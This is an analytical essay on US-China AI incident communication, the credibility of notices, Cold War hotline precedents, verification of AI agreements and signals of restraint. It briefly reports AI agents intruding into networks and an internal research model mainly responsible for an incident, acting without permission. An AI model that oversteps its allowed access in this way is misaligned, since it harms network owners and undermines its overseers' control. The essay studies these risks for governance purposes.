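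In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose filling these gaps with a standing body modeled on the regular consultations in which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. The body would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks survive when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. The reviews might be the most useful part, because officials could learn from harmless cases how far to trust the other side's explanations.

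Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, but the meeting answered few of the open questions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) mentions Xi's call to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control, but not the channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they hadn't discussed definitions.

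The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written agreement would leave a good deal open. Humans were involved throughout the merchant ship episode, including the analyst who had relied on the chatbot.

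### Would anyone believe a notice?

Suppose the channel works and China finds American AI agents in the computers of a large port. Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate operation are equally likely. Washington then sends a notice that a company has lost control of its agents.

An honest government might send that notice 60% of the time, because in the other 40% it wouldn't yet know what had happened. An attacker might send it 30% of the time as cover. The notice would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a 50% probability of an accident to only 67%, so Chinese officials would be right to stay suspicious.

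The notice would be much more convincing if it arrived before China had found the agents. An attacker would rarely reveal an operation that was still secret, because the victim would shut it down. If an honest government managed to give such early notice 30% of the time and an attacker did so 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 30, and the probability of an accident would rise to 97%. OpenAI's email to Australia, though late and badly addressed, was an early notice in this sense because it alerted the government to a breach it had missed.

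So the most believable notices depend on companies catching their own agents before the victims do. OpenAI came forward publicly about the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had, but Hugging Face still believed it. The two companies could compare their records of the same events, and OpenAI brought in outside reviewers. American and Chinese security agencies would be much less willing to exchange such records, which might reveal weaknesses in their networks or how they detect intruders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

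A truthful notice could also cause a different kind of alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that a highly capable research model kept for internal use was mainly responsible for the incident. If Washington had to explain a similar accident to Beijing, it might have to reveal that an American laboratory had a more powerful model than anyone in China had realised. The explanation would calm fears of a cyberattack but increase fears of an intelligence recursion. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, but the more a government leaves out, the less convincing its notice will be.

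Fear of prosecution also gives a company a reason to consult its lawyers before it tells anyone about an accident. Australia's inquiry, for example, is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. Governments may well want to punish careless developers, but they would get faster notice if they punished companies more severely for failing to report an accident than for causing it.

### What Cold War hotlines suggest

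The hotline between Washington and Moscow, a teleprinter link, opened in August 1963, after the two governments had struggled to exchange messages quickly during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from its carriers towards it. The purpose of the flights was ambiguous, so Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

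The notice was useful because it came quickly and Soviet forces could watch what the aircraft did next. If the aircraft had attacked Egypt, the Soviets would have known within the hour that Johnson had lied. A claim about an AI agent inside a network can't be checked this way, because the agent could behave harmlessly for months before doing damage.

Leaders have also used the hotline to lie. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. Carter didn't believe the reply, and the exchange didn't help settle the dispute. A hotline can correct a mistake when both sides want to avoid a fight, but it can't make a hostile government tell the truth.

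The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better Cold War model for the text that Washington and Beijing still lack. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The trigger was fairly clear, and it covered unexplained events, so neither side had to wait until it understood what had happened. The comparison is limited because governments owned all the nuclear weapons and could count them, while companies own the AI models and the number of running copies changes by the minute.

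China's record with hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials have sometimes seen crisis lines as a way for the United States to make risky behaviour near China safer for itself, and silence as a way to show displeasure. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might make crisis calls more likely to be answered.

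Even when a government is willing to communicate, a message can fail to reach the right people in time. Norway's notice about its research rocket in 1995 never reached the Russian radar crews, and OpenAI's email waited in a mailbox that staff checked once a day. Regular tests of the channel would help. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, and both ends had staff assigned to watch for incoming messages.

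### Whether 2026 sounded an alarm

The events of 2026 seem to have served partly as a fire alarm. The world's two leading AI powers resumed talks that had lapsed for two years. In September the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building, and Marles called the Australian breach "a warning". OpenAI also announced a new system for tracking and disclosing cases where its models act without permission.

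The intrusions cannot have restarted the talks, because Trump and Xi agreed to them in May, before the public had heard about the intrusion at Hugging Face. American officials were already exploring an emergency channel then. If any single event restarted the talks, it was the unveiling of Mythos, but the evidence for that is largely what officials told reporters. They may have preferred a dramatic reason to a dull one, such as needing something to announce at a summit. The summer's incidents probably made the channel easier to justify and runaway agents harder to dismiss as theoretical.

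Trump's statements don't suggest that a warning signal had alarmed him. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The White House announced the channel 11 days later. Shortly before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

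These positions can be reconciled, because someone can think that human extinction is a fantasy and still want a telephone number to call when an AI breaks into a power station. The channel was also easy to support, since it restricts no company and Trump could back it without admitting that he had been wrong about anything. Nothing in 2026 made everyone act at once, but the incidents did persuade governments to prepare for more of the same kind.

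This gives some support to Katja Grace's view that groups can respond to a danger step by step without a decisive moment. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would not treat early misbehaviour as evidence of a much larger threat. Testing the two views against each other would require seeing whether governments keep adding measures as incidents continue, or get used to the incidents.

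Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force. The choice is natural for a government that sees AI mainly as a security problem. Clayton would also be among the first officials to tell the president whether an unexplained intrusion was an attack. He would therefore have to decide how much to trust a message from Beijing saying it was not.

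## Whether inspection and deliberate signals can remove the doubt

A government that doesn't trust a rival's explanation can ask to send inspectors. They could not tell it whether the rival was close to an intelligence recursion, because they would have no agreed sign to look for. They could only answer narrower questions, but those answers might still decide whether an agreement is possible, since states may refuse to sign one they can't check, as Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

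### Turning a worry into a rule

The states would first agree on a rule, such as a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model. Each would then declare its large data centres and what it ran in them, and inspectors would check the declarations. An undeclared data centre would break the agreement even if its owner used it only to forecast the weather, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

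In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work obey the rule?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
- Does anyone have a large data centre that they haven't declared?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state will hide a data centre, so its chance of getting caught will be about 20%.

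The level of the limit also affects how long a secret site would need to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI, four of which limit the computation used to train a model. The strictest limit is 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), and the loosest is 10^27, a thousand times higher. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A secret site with 10,000 of these chips would exceed the strictest limit in about three days and the loosest in about eight years. With 100,000 chips, it would need more than nine months to exceed the loosest limit.

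Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of these sizes, so inspectors would have some chance of enforcing the loose limit and very little of enforcing the strict one. Cheating would also get harder to detect each time states lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

A rule that inspectors can check perfectly may also miss the danger. A laboratory could obey a limit on training while running thousands of copies of a finished model to do research. To prevent that, states would need a rule about how laboratories use their models, and use is much harder to check than the number of chips a laboratory owns. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

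### What inspectors could use

| Method | What it can show | How a state could evade it | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Leave old chips off the list or divert new ones | Feasible for new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| On-site inspection | Whether a declared site matches its declaration | Cheat between visits or at another site | Yes, but not continuously |
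| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Disguise forbidden work or keep it within the margin of error | Only as a rough check |
| Hardware that reports or limits its own use | What a chip ran, or whether it had permission to run it | Break the chip's security or use chips without the feature | Not against a determined state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Tell only a few loyal people | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

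A chip registry would record each AI chip's owner and location from when it left the factory, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the chips were where the registry listed them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips, because so few companies can make them. No state can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, and if tracking broke down, the parties could stop production altogether.

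Chips that already exist are harder to register. Nobody has traced the owners of many of them, so the registry would start without these chips, which could fill several secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An American registry would do little to reassure China unless Chinese inspectors could test it.

On-site inspection is the most familiar method, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use. Inspectors could count the chips in a building and compare them with the registry. They could also check the building's design for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most demanding kind of audit, which would combine short-notice visits with constant monitoring for deception, is not yet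 feasible. A visit also doesn't show what the chips computed before the inspectors arrived.

Power meters could cover some of the time between visits. If a site draws 90 megawatts when its declared work should need 60, its owner would have to explain the difference. But an owner might declare an inefficient program and run an efficient one, which would leave chips free for secret work. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error is also enough to hide the work of 5,000. Power records are less useful for finding undeclared sites, because bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a lot of power around the clock.

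Inspectors could check declared work by repeating random parts of a training run to see whether they get nearly the same result. A cheater might be able to fake results that pass this check, and researchers are still looking for tests that would expose the fakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a computing cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare the raw record with the declarations. The method doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but it wouldn't help find undeclared clusters.

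The most precise evidence would come from the chips. An AI chip could sign a record of which program it ran on which data, or be built to run only with a current licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor that would be added to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to certify what the chip does. Rival blocs that didn't trust each other's engineers could each supply one of these processors, and the device would lock if the two processors' results did not match.

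A state could try to corrupt the processors in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, which would defend well against large-scale cheating but poorly against theft. If 1,000 devices were bad, the tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and if 5,000 were bad, the chance would be over 99%. But a single bad device would escape testing 99.9% of the time, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model from the protected system.

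Existing chips are not secure enough for this job. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers often can't fix such flaws once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Attaching separate devices to existing chips would avoid some of this cost, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

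Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Inspectors could meet all the relevant staff regularly and in private, so that a meeting would not mark anyone out as an informer, and could offer rewards for reports. The size of AI projects would help inspectors. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on its first Gemini models lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. If a state confined the secret to 20 people, the chance would fall to about 18%.

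An intelligence recursion would make such small secrets easier to keep, because AI would replace human researchers. Some people would still have to lead the laboratory and maintain its machines, but fewer would know what the research was for. A state can also choose people it trusts and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

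### Many checks and many false accusations

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose inspectors have ten independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching a violation. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 89%.

This is the best argument for combining methods, but it holds only if the methods are independent. If all ten checks use records from the same computer, a state that falsifies those records defeats them all at once, and the chance of catching it stays close to 20%. Meters, chip records and interviews are a better combination because a state would need different people and different tricks to defeat each one. The people it recruited to tamper with the meters could also become whistleblowers.

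More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the ten checks wrongly flags an innocent site once in a thousand inspections, the ten together do so about 1% of the time. Inspectors who visit 100 innocent sites every month would then raise one false alarm a month on average. In a crisis, a frightened government might take any of these false alarms as the proof it had been waiting for.

How much to trust an accusation depends on how likely cheating is in the first place. If one of the 100 sites is cheating, inspectors should expect 0.89 correct accusations and 0.99 false ones each month, so an accusation is right slightly less than half the time. If there is only a 10% chance that one of them is cheating, an accusation is right about 8% of the time.

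If an independent follow-up inspection confirms 90% of real violations and 1% of false alarms, false accusations fall from 12 a year to about one every eight years. The first alarm and the inspection together still catch 80% of violations. The agreement should therefore set out the steps between a first alarm and an accusation.

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly demanding steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then request access that the agreement wouldn't normally allow. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some of its chips while they investigated. A pause would quickly stop a violation at a declared site, but it might cost the owner a lot of money and wouldn't affect a hidden site.

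The early steps work best if officials from both sides already meet regularly. From 1972, American and Soviet officials had a standing commission where they could raise doubts about compliance without making a public accusation.

The inspectors can show their evidence to every party at once, so it can become common knowledge, unlike a spy's secret report. The accused state can reply, and a neutral government can judge the reply.

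### How inspection can do harm

The chief objection is that inspectors may learn too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If reassuring a rival requires a state to show more than it safely can, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

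Iraq shows that the danger is real. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors searched the country for forbidden weapons, and American intelligence used their operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included units that protected Saddam Hussein. The inspectors' access had probably helped Iraq's enemies learn how he stayed safe.

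The trade-off can be much milder. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used a radiation detector to tell the two apart without dismantling them, because their different warhead arrangements gave off different patterns of neutrons. AI has no equivalent. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

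Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so that access would reveal much more than the system under inspection. Nuclear inspectors who visit a power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors examining a leading AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would fail.

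Inspection could even spread the danger, because an inspector who learned how a rival had automated its research would know how to start a recursion in their own country.

### Checks that keep secrets

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can test a secret without seeing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing such secrets.

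One version uses a guarded room of computers. The inspecting state supplies the computers and ensures that nobody tampers with them. The other state loads its model and lets nothing out of the room except the word "pass" or "fail". Inspectors learn whether the model obeys the rule but never get a copy. Some recent chips offer a simpler version, in which each side encrypts its data and the chip decrypts it only for a program both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used such chips in a trial with Anthropic, though a company that wants a test to succeed is easier to work with than a hostile state.

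This reply seems to answer part of the objection. Vaynman and Volpe are right that a detailed rule, such as a ban on AI that designs its own successors, would need deep access, and that the technology for doing that safely isn't ready. But inspectors could enforce a cap on the number of chips a state owns without examining any models. They would need to know where the chips were, which is much less sensitive than how the models worked. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, although each could have used the other's list to choose targets.

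The rules that are easiest to check are therefore the least targeted. A cap on chips would protect secrets fairly well but would also restrict harmless projects. A ban on recursion alone would leave ordinary business free, but inspectors would have to watch the research that companies guard most closely. Sealed tests might eventually make this narrower rule practical, but they wouldn't find a hidden data centre, because a state can't have a model tested without admitting that the model exists.

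A state that expects a rival to sabotage its AI projects has good reason not to reveal where they are. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could therefore discourage the inspections that its supporters hope it will bring about.

### The cartel proposal

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI as such, so that states could see what their rivals were building and perhaps agree to limit particular weapons. A cartel of the leading AI states and companies would set common standards and exclude anyone who broke them. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware, and explain their decisions in terms people could follow.

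Rockets are a precedent for making similar technologies look different. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space launchers were deployed in much the same way. The two superpowers later put their missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while space agencies kept their launchers above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. Observers could then tell them apart more easily, though neither government had made the change for that reason.

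Companies might join a cartel to avoid losing customers. American chemical companies supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could demand that suppliers follow the standards.

A watermark would show that a system was military, but a state with something to hide would leave it out, so an unmarked system could still be military. The proposal therefore includes audits, which bring back some of the access problem. Vaynman and Volpe hope that if states adopt the standards early, cheating later will be expensive and conspicuous.

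Their cartel also depends on three assumptions that a frightened cabinet would not share: that no state could keep a secret lead for long, that the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and that companies would make their breakthroughs fairly public. The last assumption looks weaker now that leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. A cartel might still help rivals recognise each other's armed drones or AI-guided missiles, but it would be much less help to a government that thinks a rival may be months from unbeatable power.

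### Showing restraint

Inspectors can examine what a state has, but not what it plans to do. Even with complete access to every American data centre, Chinese leaders would still have to guess how an American president would use a superintelligence.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a strategy they call restraint. A promise alone would not be very convincing, since a government that planned to dominate others would make the same promise to avoid an attack. The United States would need to send a costly signal, an action meant to require sacrifices that such a government would not make.

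One type, called tying hands, creates a penalty for later breaking a promise. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominating its rivals. If such a government values dominance at 500 and its reputation at 50, it will make the promise and then break it. The penalty might be small in practice. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they think the country benefited, and foreign governments can't easily punish a state that has just overpowered them.

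Another type is a sunk cost, which a state pays immediately and never gets back. States often use sunk costs to show they are willing to fight. For example, mobilising troops is expensive, so a bluffing government may decide it isn't worth the money.

A signal of restraint, by contrast, benefits an aggressive government more than a restrained one. Suppose a signal costs 30 and persuades a rival not to attack, which is worth 100 to any government. A restrained government gains 70 by sending it. An aggressive government gains the same 70 and later gets another 500 from dominance. Since both would send the signal, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the rival learns nothing from it. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help, because the aggressive government would keep paying until it was ready to attack.

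Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state can recover by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy them. The risk of losing the chips would give the United States a reason to keep its word that doesn't depend on its reputation. But few presidents would agree to put so much computing power in foreign hands, and a government with overwhelming military power might take the chips back.

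### Why today's promise may not last

Two problems affect nearly all these signals. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. If a country's economy grows tenfold, a fixed deposit that was worth 5% of it is then worth only 0.5%.

The other is the type-shift problem. A government's intentions can change, so a foreign government could believe everything the current president says and still be afraid. Voters may replace a cautious president, or a president who sincerely wanted restraint may think differently once dominance is possible. If each of the next three administrations had an 80% chance of honouring a promise, the chance that all three would honour it is about half.

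A state could avoid both problems by making an attack impossible. It might build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest consider such guarantees speculative. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to confirm that no unrestricted copy existed anywhere. Someone might also use a defensive weapon offensively by faking the attack that triggers it.

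Automatic penalties raise a similar difficulty, because states can still dispute whether a penalty is lawful. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snapback" procedure, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had lawfully returned.

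Less ambitious steps are available now. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and the Pentagon could allow more oversight of secret weapons built with AI. Regular talks would also help with the type-shift problem by giving foreign officials fresh evidence as American leaders changed. But any of these steps could alarm foreign officials instead of reassuring them. Beijing might take a new rule for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

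Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions and will believe actions over words. A country that promises restraint while racing to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to pay more attention to the race than to the promise.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Restraint doesn't have to convince a rival completely. It only has to bring the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

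Suppose Chinese leaders would attack if they saw more than an 8% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy their state. They think there is a 50% chance that AI can provide the power to do this, a 50% chance that the United States will get that power if it can, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against them. Multiplying these gives 10%, so they would attack. If American signals lowered the 40% estimate to 30%, the total would fall to 7.5% and they would wait. By Bayes' rule, a signal could do this if a restrained government were only about 1.6 times as likely to send it as an aggressive one. Talks, appointments and new laws might together be enough.

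If Chinese leaders got unmistakable proof that AI can deliver decisive power and that the United States is about to have it, the first two figures would rise to 100% and the chance of destruction to 40%. A signal could bring that chance down to 8% only if it were nearly eight times as likely to come from a restrained government as from an aggressive one. Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure available today would be that convincing.

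Clear evidence about capabilities therefore makes it harder to reassure a rival about intentions. Inspections would make both tasks easier if they showed that a rival had no secret project, but if they revealed a recursion, the two sides would urgently need a signal that neither had prepared. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only until then, so the signal would not have to work forever.

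Even modest signals take time to arrange. In 2014, 2021 and 2023, members of Congress introduced bills to strengthen its control over decisions to go to war, and none became law.
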